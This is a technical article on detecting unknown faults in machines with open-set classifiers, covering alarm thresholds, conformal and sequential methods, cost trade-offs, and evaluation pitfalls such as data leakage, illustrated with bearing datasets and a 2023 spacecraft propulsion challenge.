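On the Case Western Reserve bearings, the H-score was between 94.6% and 98.5%, but the speeds in training and testing differed by less than 4%. Bearings from Paderborn University were a harder test, with scores between 79.7% and 98.8%. The lowest score came from raising only the sideways force on the bearing, from 400 to 1,000 newtons, while the highest came when the speed rose from 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute and the load also changed. The size of a change in operating conditions is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a classifier.

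An H-score of 79.7% could mean that the method recognised 98% of known samples and rejected 67% of unknown ones, or the reverse. The researchers do not report the two rates, so engineers cannot tell whether to expect missed faults or false alarms. They also chose the ratio limit of 0.3 after comparing several values on three of the Paderborn test tasks, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

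### What each remedy can hide

The most direct remedy is to give the model the operating condition as an input. In the pump example, suppose the expected value of the first feature is 20(L − 0.5), where L is the load and L = 1 is full load. A value of 5 is then normal at three-quarter load but 5 standard deviations too low at full load. The model can now separate the two cases, which it could not do from the features alone. It still has to interpolate between the loads in its training data, so the training recordings should span the range that the machine will use. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) suggests that training at several constant speeds within the range a classifier will later encounter helps it handle varying speed.

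*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) separates control variables from other sensor readings. Its autoencoder receives both but reconstructs only the sensor readings, so an unusual setting does not directly raise the score. A small extra network then uses only the control variables to correct the predictions for new conditions. On the flow facility at Cranfield University, this raised the AUROC for a blocked separator inlet from 0.73 to 0.83, but left it at 0.61 for a blocked air line.

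One possible reason is that the control variables include the measured air flow. A blocked air line reduces that flow, so the model may treat the fault as a new setting. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the model the flow the operator requested instead of the measured flow.

Another remedy is to normalise the data to remove the effect of the operating condition. If the program samples vibration at fixed shaft angles instead of fixed times, the impacts from a pit in a bearing race are the same number of samples apart at every speed. Other forms of normalisation also remove signs of faults. Subtracting each window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the readings 50, 52 and 54 into the same values as 55, 57.2 and 59.4, so the program can't detect a sensor that reads 10% too high.

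Li and colleagues combine normalisation within each window with a second normalisation that preserves more of the differences between windows. Using only the first reduced accuracy from 98% to 87% in one of their tests. Normalising with the latest data is also risky because those data may already contain a fault. Sun and Fink found that one method that does this lowered the F1 score for an air leak in a second flow facility from 0.62 to 0.36.

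Engineers can also train a separate model for each operating mode. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained autoencoders on three modes of the Tennessee Eastman process. The separate models had an average AUROC of 0.72 across the plant's 28 faults, compared with 0.68 for a single model trained on all three modes. When the plant changed mode without notice, the separate models always raised an alarm, while the single model detected as few as two of nine changes.

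Islam and Carden count this as a failure of the pooled model, but that model had learned all three modes as normal. The result also means the separate models will raise false alarms if the mode label is wrong. If the system picks whichever model fits best, it will miss a fault that resembles another mode. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, needs no mode label because it fits one PCA model to normal data from several production rates, but that model accepts a wider range of readings.

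The last remedy is to report "new condition" separately from "unknown fault". *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) computes one set of indexes for the operating condition and another for the controllers' actions. If a plant moves to a new temperature and holds it, the first set should change and the second should soon return to normal. However, a small constant leak can produce the same pattern once the controllers have compensated for it.

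If the system receives the operator's settings, it can tell a new fault from a new operating condition more directly. Readings that don't fit a familiar setting suggest a fault. If the setting itself is unfamiliar, the system should report "new condition, health not confirmed". An operator who has just raised the load will expect that message and may overlook a fault that began at the same time. Until engineers have recorded healthy operation at the new load, the system should keep running checks that don't depend on the load, such as comparing two flow meters on the same pipe.

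## Setting the alarm threshold

The best threshold for an open-set classifier depends on the scores of both known and unknown samples, but engineers usually have only the known ones. If future data resemble the data they used, they can therefore choose how often the system flags a known state as unknown, but not how many unknown faults it catches.

Suppose the scores of known samples follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If a new fault raises the average score to 4 without changing the spread, the system flags 99% of its samples, but if the fault raises the average only to 1, the system flags 26%. An engineer can't tell from the known data which of these faults will occur.

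### A percentile of known scores

The simplest method is to score known samples that the network has not trained on and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With 1,000 samples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-largest score. Training samples are unsuitable because their scores are unusually low. The nearest-neighbour score is an extreme case, since every training sample is at distance zero from itself.

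The actual false alarm rate depends on which samples the engineers happened to collect. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when engineers use n independent samples to set the threshold for a target rate α, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 samples and a target of 10%, about one sample set in 18 gives an actual rate above 15%. With 1,600 samples and a target of 1%, about 3% of sample sets give a rate above 1.5%. Low targets need more data because only a few samples lie near the threshold.

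A single threshold for all states can also concentrate the false alarms in one of them. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, simulated a motor-driven valve for a space launcher's engine. They set a threshold on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, with a target false-alarm rate of 1% per window. No run from three of the four known states ever exceeded the threshold, but 9 of the 60 runs from the fourth did and were wrongly flagged as unknown. In that state, all nine of the simulation's parameters were outside their normal ranges, so the false alarms were all for the most severe known fault. A separate threshold for each state would avoid this, but it requires enough fresh samples of every state.

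### Extreme value theory and OpenMax

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed, often with a Weibull curve. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used it to build OpenMax, a replacement for softmax. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training samples and measures how far each sample lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances, 20 per class in their experiments. A new sample at distance d gets the rejection probability

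q = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ) if d > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The location τ is where the curve starts, the scale λ sets how far it stretches, and the shape κ determines how quickly it levels off. If a fit gives τ = 3, λ = 1 and κ = 2, then q = 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63 at distance 4 and q = 1 − e⁻⁴ = 0.98 at distance 5. Rejecting samples with q above 0.95 then means rejecting those farther away than 4.73.

q is the share of the class's largest distances that the curve places below d, not the probability that a sample is unknown. If the 20 fitted distances came from 1,000 samples, they represent 2% of the class. The curve places 1.8% of that 2% beyond distance 5, so about 4 in 10,000 known samples should lie that far out.

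The curve can therefore estimate false alarm rates too low to count directly, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape. With a shape of 1.5, about 12 known samples in 10,000 would lie beyond distance 5. Twenty distances are too few to tell the two shapes apart reliably.

Bendale and Boult thought the right threshold on q depends on the unknown classes, so they did not use a fixed one. Their method, OpenMax, moves part of the leading logits to an extra "unknown" class and then applies softmax. As a simplified example, we adjust only the largest logit of the bearing window with logits 1, 0.5, 0, 6 and 2. At distance 5, the inner-race logit falls from 6 to 0.11 and the other 5.89 goes to "unknown", which then has a probability of 96%. At distance 4, that probability is 67%. At distance 3 or less, the inner-race fault keeps its probability of 97%.

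The full version adjusts several of the top-ranked classes, with smaller adjustments for those ranked lower. The printed algorithm uses 1 − q where, according to the accompanying text, it should use q. As printed, it would penalise familiar samples.

OpenMax also rejects a sample if its largest probability is below a second threshold. Bendale and Boult tuned the settings on data that included unknown images, so the method still needs some examples of unknowns. On 80,000 test images, OpenMax was 4.3 percentage points more accurate than softmax with its best threshold. It was unlikely to reject unknown classes that were close variants of known ones, such as another species of shark, and new faults often resemble known faults in the same way.

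On the multimode chemical plant, Li and colleagues found that OpenMax flagged only 1.5% of known samples as unknown. But its overall accuracy was 73%, which implies that it accepted about 60% of the unknown samples. Softmax's overall accuracy was 83%. On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, OpenMax was more accurate than softmax, at 71% against 58%.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn a score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of n fresh known samples, called the calibration set:

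p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p = 3/100. The system raises an alarm when p is at most the chosen level α. In practice this is a percentile threshold, but the formula has a proof that holds for any number n of calibration scores.

The proof assumes that the new sample and the calibration samples are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. If the new sample comes from a known state, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the k largest is k/(n + 1), so the chance that p is at most α is no more than α, and ties can only make alarms rarer.

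The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scores each window at random satisfies it, yet at α = 5% flags only 5% of unknown faults. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, add that the guarantee requires the scoring rule to stay fixed after training. Some detectors in a popular software library don't meet this condition, so their p-values are invalid.

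The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration samples. An alarm level of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 samples, and with fewer the system can never raise an alarm. With exactly 9,999, it raises one only when a score exceeds every calibration score, so one odd recording can set the threshold. The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all calibration sets. For about one set in 20 of this size, the actual rate will be above 3 in 10,000.

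Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the guarantee hold for a chosen share of calibration sets. For a share of 90%, one version raises the smallest possible p-value to about 4.6/n, so the same alarm level needs about 46,000 samples. At one window a second, a machine produces 9,999 windows in under three hours. But neighbouring windows are similar, and if only one window a minute counts as independent, collecting 9,999 independent windows takes about a week.

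Exchangeability fails when a sensor drifts or the machine runs at a load missing from the calibration set. If the calibration set covers the new conditions but in different proportions, engineers can give more weight to the samples that resemble current operation. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that weighting cannot make up for conditions with no calibration samples.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, update such weights continuously. Their system forecasts a signal and ranks each forecast error among past errors, giving more weight to those that keep the p-values evenly spread. On seven collections of time series, with forecasts from the TiRex model, its average false alarm rate was 8.4%, compared with 10.7% for unweighted conformal p-values. Both rates were measured at thresholds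 chosen with hindsight to give the best detection results, so they are not estimates of the rate a plant would get. The system also adapts quickly to the data around an anomaly. Martinez Gil and colleagues welcome this because it reduces repeated alarms, but the system also soon stops flagging a persistent fault.

Conformal methods can also produce a list of possible diagnoses by testing each known state separately and keeping those they cannot rule out. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) applies this to bearings and uses the average length of the list as a measure of uncertainty. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), on railway signalling equipment, treats an empty list as a sign of a new anomaly. The list is empty when the classifier is not confident enough in any known state,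 so this check misses a new fault that the classifier confidently mistakes for a known one.

### Rare faults and frequent false alarms

A false alarm rate that looks low in a test can be too high for use in a plant. A detector that checks one window of data per second checks 86,400 windows a day, so a 5% false alarm rate gives 4,320 false alarms a day.

Most alarms are also false when faults are rare. Suppose 10 windows in 100,000 contain an unknown fault, and the system detects 95% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%:

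- Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000

Only about 1 alarm in 500 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would leave about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real if the detection rate stayed at 95%. However, the detection rate usually falls because a stricter threshold misses more faults.

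When engineers search an archive, they can limit the share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m. It then flags the k samples with the smallest p-values. Under suitable conditions, the expected share of alarms that are false is at most α.

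The procedure needs a large calibration set when faults are rare. To flag 10 windows from one day's archive with α = 10%, all ten p-values must be at most 10 × 0.1/86,400 = 1/86,400. This requires at least 86,399 calibration windows, which is another full day of recordings.

### Combining windows over time

A fault usually lasts longer than one window, while many false alarms are brief. A system can therefore wait to raise an alarm until at least k of n windows pass the threshold. The table assumes one window a second, a false alarm rate of 5% per window and a fault that makes 60% of windows pass the threshold. It treats windows as independent and divides the day into separate blocks of n windows.

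| Rule | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the fault in one block | Length of block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any window | 4,320 | 60% | 1 second |
| 3 of 5 windows | 20 | 68% | 5 seconds |
| 5 of 10 windows | 0.6 | 83% | 10 seconds |

Waiting ten seconds removes almost all the false alarms and catches the fault more reliably. But if the fault made only 20% of windows exceed the threshold, the 5-of-10 rule would catch it in just 3% of ten-window blocks.

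Overlapping windows invalidate this calculation. Basora and colleagues used windows of 100 readings and started a new one every 10 readings, so each reading appears in ten windows. A single electrical spike can push all ten over the threshold and satisfy the 5-of-10 rule.

The windows in their development data depended strongly on each other. An average run had about 2,650 windows. If these had been independent, a false alarm rate of 1% would have produced a false alarm in practically every run, but most runs had none. The false alarms were concentrated in a few runs, where they persisted. To clear every run from a known state, the system would have had to wait for 2,107 flagged windows before raising an alarm, about four-fifths of an average run.

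Basora and colleagues set the threshold at 100 flagged windows, equivalent to about one second of new data. At most 1% of known runs were then falsely flagged as unknown, and the system caught every unknown run. But they made the unknown runs by applying large shifts to simulated signals from the training data, and the reconstruction errors were so high that any threshold they considered would have caught these runs. Engineers can get a more realistic false alarm rate by counting alarms over complete new runs instead of multiplying the rates of single windows.

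A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also uses the size of each score. It starts at zero and updates after every window:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

Here xᵢ is the score, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and k is a slack that pulls the sum back towards zero during normal operation. The system raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, a fault that raises the average score by 1 standard deviation adds about 0.5 to C per window.

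For independent, bell-shaped scores, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 940 windows (16 minutes) | 10 windows |
| 10 | 141,000 windows (39 hours) | 20 windows |

Doubling the limit doubles the delay but makes false alarms 150 times rarer. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves a similar relation for a monitor of trajectory predictions, where the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit.

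The slack has to be chosen carefully, because too large a value prevents any alarm. Basora and colleagues also applied a CUSUM to the probability of a known fault, with a reference value of 0.75 and a slack printed as 2. A probability is at most 1, so under their printed formula the sum would never rise above zero. Their system did detect faults, so their code must have differed from the printed formula.

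*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives the shortest delay any method can achieve when false alarms are very rare. It is log(A)/D, where A is the average number of windows between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between faulty and normal data. For the fault in the table, D is 0.5, so with A = 141,000 the formula gives 24 windows, close to the CUSUM's 20. The paper's method approaches this limit without knowing either distribution in advance.

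### Limiting false alarms over a machine's lifetime

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Conformal martingales can instead limit the chance of ever raising one. They work like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that p-values will be small. In one version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, each window multiplies the stake by 0.5/√p. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be for known states, the average factor is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Starting from a stake of 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row bring it to 125 and raise the alarm.

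The drawback is that the stake usually shrinks during normal operation, so a fault late in a machine's life would go undetected for far too long. After 1,000 typical normal windows, the stake would take about 123 windows with p = 0.01 to reach 100. After 10,000, it would take about 1,200.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve much of this problem in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) by reserving part of the initial stake for bets that start later. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid this growth. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales. These tests used artificial data and distorted photographs, not data from machines.

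Liu and colleagues compare every new score with a fixed reference set, so a persistent fault cannot become part of the normal range. However, the method must allow for errors in that set. With 1,000 reference samples and a simple 95% confidence band, the allowance is 0.043. If a fault shifts the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.47, the method cannot reliably detect it, however long it runs. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also guarantees the false alarm rate for any calibration size and monitoring period, but can guarantee detection only if the fault changes the feature that the method monitors. Overlapping windows also undermine the lifetime guarantees, because one disturbance can count as evidence of a fault several times in a row.

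### Weighing a missed fault against a needless stop

A threshold should also reflect what each error costs. Suppose a needless stop costs S and a missed fault costs M, and that stopping in time avoids the whole loss. If the probability of a fault is P, continuing costs PM on average and stopping costs (1 − P)S. The machine should stop when

P > S / (S + M).

With S = $10,000 and M = $5 million, it should stop once P exceeds 0.2%.

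The right P depends on how common faults are. Basora and colleagues set a threshold of 0.75 on the classifier's probability for detecting known faults, because they considered false alarms worse than missed faults. By the formula, this threshold implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed fault. But faults made up 75% of their training data and 15% of their final test data. Correcting for that difference turns a reported probability of 0.75 into 0.15, so the same threshold implies that a missed fault is almost six times as bad as a false alarm.

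For an unknown fault, engineers have no reliable P, so it is easier to compare yearly costs:

yearly cost = F × S + r × (1 − D) × M

F is the number of needless stops a year, r is the number of unknown faults a year, and D is the share of those faults that the system catches. The table compares three thresholds, using the same costs as before.

| Threshold | Needless stops a year | Faults caught | Yearly cost with one fault every 2 years | Yearly cost with one fault every 20 years |
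|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 70% | $800,000 | $125,000 |
| Medium | 20 | 90% | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| Low | 100 | 95% | $1,125,000 | $1,012,500 |

The medium threshold is cheapest if unknown faults occur every 2 years, and the high one if they occur every 20. Engineers can estimate F from fresh runs in known states and S from the plant's records of past stops. The other three inputs are largely guesses. Testing on held-out faults gives D only for those faults, M depends on what the unknown fault would damage, and r is the rate of faults that have not yet been recorded.

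Engineers can still work out which guesses about r would change the decision. Moving from the high to the medium threshold adds 15 needless stops a year, which cost $150,000. It also catches another 20% of unknown faults, which saves r × $1 million a year. The change pays for itself if r is above 0.15, or about one unknown fault every seven years. Judging whether unknown faults are more frequent than that is easier than estimating r exactly.

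## Testing on faults the classifier has never seen

The expected loss from a threshold depends on the share of unknown faults that the detector catches. Testing on held-out faults gives a useful estimate of this share only if the test is as hard as real operation, and many published tests are easier. In real operation, a new fault may occur on a replacement part or at a new load.

### A procedure for held-out faults

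A sound test has six steps:

1. Hold out whole fault modes. If outer-race damage is to be the unknown fault, remove every recording of it from training, whatever its size, position or load.
2. Keep the final held-out faults out of tuning. If the team needs unknown faults to choose a score or its settings, it should use different ones.
3. Divide the recordings of known states by machine, or at least by run, into training, calibration and test sets.
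4. Add test recordings of known states under operating conditions that are missing from training.
5. Fix the threshold on the calibration set before scoring any held-out fault.
6. Score the test data once. Report the false acceptance rate and the detection delay for each held-out fault, and the false alarm rate for each known state and operating condition.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* describes a bearing dataset from the University of Ottawa that suits most of this procedure. It covers 20 bearings, each recorded while healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong one. Five bearings have inner-race faults, five outer-race faults, five ball faults and five faults in the cage, which keeps the balls apart.

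Suppose cage faults are the unknown fault type. From each of the other three groups, engineers could use three bearings for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. They could also test the detector on recordings of the five cage bearings from before the fault developed. If it flags these recordings, it is reacting to an unfamiliar bearing and not to the cage fault. The dataset has only one load and one speed, so step 4 would need other recordings.

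The same dataset shows why results should be reported separately for each fault type. When researchers trained a network on all four fault types and tested it on new bearings, the AUROC was above 0.967 for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults but 0.808 for cage faults. At a threshold that caught 90% of cage-fault windows, the network also flagged 46% of windows without a cage fault. The average AUROC over the four types was 0.931, so a reader who saw only the average would miss the weak result for cage faults.

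### Leakage from training to test data

Data leakage is a link between training and test data that will not exist when the system is in use. Overlapping windows are the clearest example. Suppose a program starts a new window of 504 readings every 50 readings, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their readings. If it then randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training, each test window has a 96% chance of having an immediate neighbour in the training set, and the test mostly measures how well the network has memorised its training data.

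Windows that do not overlap can still leak information between the training and test sets if they come from the same recording, because the bearing, sensor mounting and speed are the same. Splitting the data by load removes this problem but leaves the same bearing in both sets. The network can then learn to associate each bearing's peculiarities with its fault label.

Several studies have measured the effect on the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports results from two of them, by Hendriks and colleagues and by Abburi and colleagues. The table also includes the comparison from *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, which averages AUROC over the fault types.

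| Study | With leakage | With a stricter split |
|---|---|---|
| Hendriks and colleagues, deep networks | 95% accuracy (split by load) | 53% accuracy (split by fault size) |
| Abburi and colleagues, naive Bayes classifier | 85.8% accuracy (random split) | 69.5% accuracy (split by bearing) |
| *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* | AUROC 0.9996 | AUROC 0.643 |

The drop from 95% to 53% has more than one cause. Hendriks and colleagues trained the networks on one pit size and tested them on the other two, so the bearings and the pit sizes were both new. The two stricter splits still leaked healthy data, because both studies trained and tested on CWRU's only pair of healthy bearings.

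A stricter split usually also leaves fewer bearings for training, which lowers accuracy by itself. To rule this out, the third comparison kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set, using bearings from training in one and new bearings in the other. A gap between the two results therefore can't come from a difference in training data.

Leakage can also make a team choose the wrong method. The same researchers simulated bearings whose features included three signs of a fault and one identifying mark per bearing. A classifier that relied only on the signs of a fault could reach at most 90.3% accuracy, but both classifiers they tried exceeded that when tested on bearings that were also in the training set. Logistic regression scored higher than a small decision tree in that test, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set contained at least four bearings.

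These mistakes are common. An earlier review found designs prone to leakage in 40 of 41 studies that used the CWRU data. In a sample of 18 bearing papers from 2025, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

All these figures are for classifying known faults. Leakage causes two more problems when the task is to detect unknown ones. It makes the known test windows look unusually familiar, so the false alarm rate appears lower than it will be on a new machine. If the calibration windows leak too, the threshold will be too low.

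In the CWRU data, each combination of fault type, size and motor end has its own bearing, so a held-out fault always comes with an unfamiliar bearing. The known test windows, however, often come from bearings used in training. This applies to Song and colleagues' four held-out faults, because each of their known states came from a single bearing. A detector could pass such a test by recognising unfamiliar bearings rather than new faults, and would then raise an alarm every time a mechanic fitted a replacement. To rule this out, the test set must include known states on new bearings.

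Data preparation can cause smaller leaks. If a program standardises each measurement using an average over all recordings, the held-out faults influence the scale. Engineers should compute such averages from the training set alone.

### New sizes of known faults

Many tests on the CWRU data train on one size of pit and hold out another size of the same damage. A pit in the inner race causes impacts at the same rate whatever its size, so these tests mainly measure whether the detector flags a change in severity. They provide little evidence of how it would respond to a cage fault or a loss of lubricant, which disturb the vibration in other ways.

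Pits grow in service, so a detector that rejects every new size will start to label a familiar fault "unknown" just as the fault becomes dangerous. The test should therefore include new sizes of known faults and count them as known, as in the contests on the LiU-ICE engine.

Holding out a fault size also holds out a bearing only if each size has its own bearing, as in the CWRU data. In the Ottawa data, the weak and strong faults of each pair are on the same bearing, so a split by severity puts that bearing in both the training and test sets.

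Engineers must remove every size of outer-race damage, at all three positions around the bearing, from the CWRU training data to make that fault unknown to the classifier. The dataset therefore offers only three fault modes to hold out: inner race, outer race and ball.

### How much a few held-out faults can prove

The number of held-out fault modes limits what a test can show, however many recordings it contains. Suppose the held-out modes are a random sample of the faults that the machine may develop, and the detector misses a share q of all those modes. The chance that it catches all n modes in the test is

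(1 − q)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4, the bound is 53%. A detector that misses half of all fault modes would still detect all four held-out faults in about one test in 16, so a perfect result does not rule out such a detector. The table gives the bound for larger tests and for tests in which the detector misses one mode.

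| Held-out fault modes | Upper bound if it catches all | Upper bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Lowering the bound to 5% requires testing 59 fault modes without a miss, and few datasets have close to that many. If engineers held out each of the 28 disturbances in the Tennessee Eastman model in turn and the detector caught them all, the bound would still be 10%.

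More recordings of the same four faults give a more precise detection rate for those four, but n, the number of fault modes tested, is still 4. The team also has to define in advance what counts as catching a fault mode, such as an alarm within one minute in at least nine of ten runs.

Holding out each known fault in turn makes good use of a short list of faults, but it weakens the calculation. The tested networks share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. The network that goes into service is also not among those tested, because it trains on every known fault.

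The larger problem is the assumption that future faults will resemble the tested ones. Engineers can hold out only recorded faults, which are mostly those that occur often, show up clearly in sensor data or can be produced in a laboratory. A fault may be unknown because it is rare, hard to measure or hard to reproduce. The nail test on the Boeing 787 battery, for instance, produced only a mild form of the fault that later occurred.

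Engineers also choose sensors and features with the recorded faults in mind, which makes those faults easier to detect than others. For both reasons, the true share of missed fault modes could be above the bound. Similar faults also provide less evidence than distinct ones, so four pits in the same kind of bearing count as closer to one example than to four.

A team can make the test harder by holding out related faults together, such as all bearing faults or all sensor faults. This gives fewer test cases, but each is more like a truly unknown fault. The team can also simulate faults that are listed in the FMEA but have never been recorded, provided that the simulation gives no clue to which cases are faulty other than the effects of the fault itself.

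### The 2023 spacecraft challenge

A contest for the 2023 Asia-Pacific conference on prognostics and health management (PHM) shows how easily such a clue can slip in. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) helped develop the contest's simulator. Entrants had to distinguish unknown anomalies from known ones, according to PHM Society's *PHMAP 2023 Conference Data Challenge* (2023). That web page still has dates and file links from the 2022 contest, so the organisers' paper is a safer source for the details.

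In *Dataset Generation Based on 1D-CAE Modeling for Fault Diagnostics*, Tominaga, Daimon and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft propulsion system in which water flows from a tank at 2 megapascals to four valves that stand in for thrusters. Each valve opens for about 100 milliseconds and closes for about 300, three times in a row. These movements send pressure waves through the pipes, which seven sensors record 1,000 times a second. The two known faults are a valve that opens only partly and an air bubble at one of eight places.

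The training data contain 177 cases from three spacecraft, 105 of them normal. Half of the 46 test cases come from one of these spacecraft and half from a fourth spacecraft. The spacecraft differ in their valves, some of which stay open 1 millisecond longer or shorter than the others.

Six of the test cases are unknown anomalies. They cover three modes, each simulated once on each of the two spacecraft: bubbles in two places at once (a combination of known anomalies), gas mixed into the water, and a valve that opens late.

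Teams earned points for detecting a problem, for identifying its kind, for locating it and for estimating how far a faulty valve opened. The five best scores ranged from 97.26% to 100%. Three of the five teams separated the unknown cases as follows:

| Team | Rule for "unknown" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minami and Lee, in *PHM for Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* | Far from every training case | 100% |
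| Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Hybrid Approach of XGBoost and Rule-based Model for Fault Detection* | In a cluster that contains only test cases | 99.94% |
| Kato, Kato and Tanaka, in *Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Propulsion System using Time Series Classification* | Further from normal than a fully blocked valve | 99.05% |

Minami and Lee measured the distance between two recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to align them. They computed the distance from each training case to its nearest neighbour in the training set, then set the threshold at the mean of these distances plus three standard deviations. Setting the threshold therefore required no unknown cases. They labelled a test case "unknown" if its distance to the nearest training case exceeded the threshold, and gave it that training case's label if the distance was almost zero. They classified anything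 in between as a faulty valve with an opening that was missing from training, so the method treated a new size of a known fault as known.

Kato and colleagues added up the differences between each test case and normal operation. In the training data, a valve that failed to open at all caused the largest differences. They set the limit for known faults at the mean of the four such cases, one for each valve, plus three standard deviations.

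Lee and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the training and test cases together and saw two widely separated groups, one of which contained only test cases. They labelled those cases unknown. This works for a finished archive, but not for a spacecraft in flight, because its future cases are not yet available.

The overall score depends little on how a team handled unknown anomalies. Under the contest's scoring rules, a team that labelled all six unknown cases as known problems but made no other errors would still have scored 94.6%. A single such error would have lowered the score by at least 0.6 percentage points, so the teams with 100% and 99.94% must have recognised all six. The counts from Kato and colleagues also match the organisers' list, with six cases labelled unknown.

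Minami and Lee found that, during the first 100 milliseconds, training cases with the same condition were identical on all three spacecraft. Differences between valves appear only when the valves start to close. Both Minami and Lee and Kato and colleagues based their search for unknown cases on this opening period, which removed the problem of the new, fourth spacecraft. It would not do so on real hardware with noisy sensors.

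Kato and colleagues also noticed that all six unknown cases began at a pressure of 3 megapascals, although the system was supposed to run at 2. The organisers did not mention this difference when they described the three unknown modes. A rule that checked only the first pressure reading would have caught every unknown case, so the perfect results do not show that any method could detect two bubbles, gas in the water or a late valve at normal pressure. Even without this flaw, a perfect result on three fault modes would give an upper bound of 63% on the share of missed modes.

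Kato and colleagues also adjusted their estimates of the valve openings by up to 2 percentage points after looking at the daily leaderboard. This didn't affect the unknown cases, but it shows how repeated scoring lets teams tune their methods on the test data.

In a follow-up study with JAXA engineers, *A Framework for Data‒Driven Fault Diagnosis of Numerical Spacecraft Propulsion Systems*, Adachi, Khan and colleagues (2024) used a larger simulated system with 18 valves and 34 pressure sensors. Of its six unknown test cases, three combine known problems, two have a bubble in a new place, and only one, a valve that opens by accident, is a different kind of fault. To save computing time, the researchers kept a single sensor, chosen for its performance on known faults. This properly kept the unknown cases out of tuning, but a sensor that adds nothing to the diagnosis of known faults may be the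 only one that responds to a new fault. The paper leaves better handling of unknown anomalies to future work.

### Pairing each faulty run with a fault-free one

A detector's score can rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, for example because the machine warms up. If the fault always starts partway through the run, this rise will look like fault detection when scores from before and after the onset are compared.

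*OOD-RL-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, controls for this by simulating every faulty run a second time without the fault, using the same seed (the number that fixes the simulation's random choices). It then compares scores from the faulty and fault-free runs at the same time steps. The demonstration uses a simulated lunar lander, steered by a controller that learned by trial and error. Eight detectors learn normal behaviour from 30 fault-free runs and are then tested on nine disturbances, with 20 runs for each. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the disturbance begins at step 166.

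The pairing changed the ranking of the detectors. For a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, comparing scores before and after the onset gave an average AUROC of 0.901, but comparing paired runs at the same steps gave 0.539, close to chance. The researchers also labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, and the same detector reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these imaginary faults.

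How the researchers introduce a fault also matters. They added sensor noise and similar disturbances to finished recordings, because these change only the sensor readings. For a stuck engine control, they ran the simulation with the fault present to capture the controller's reaction and the resulting change in the lander's path, which editing a finished recording would have left out.

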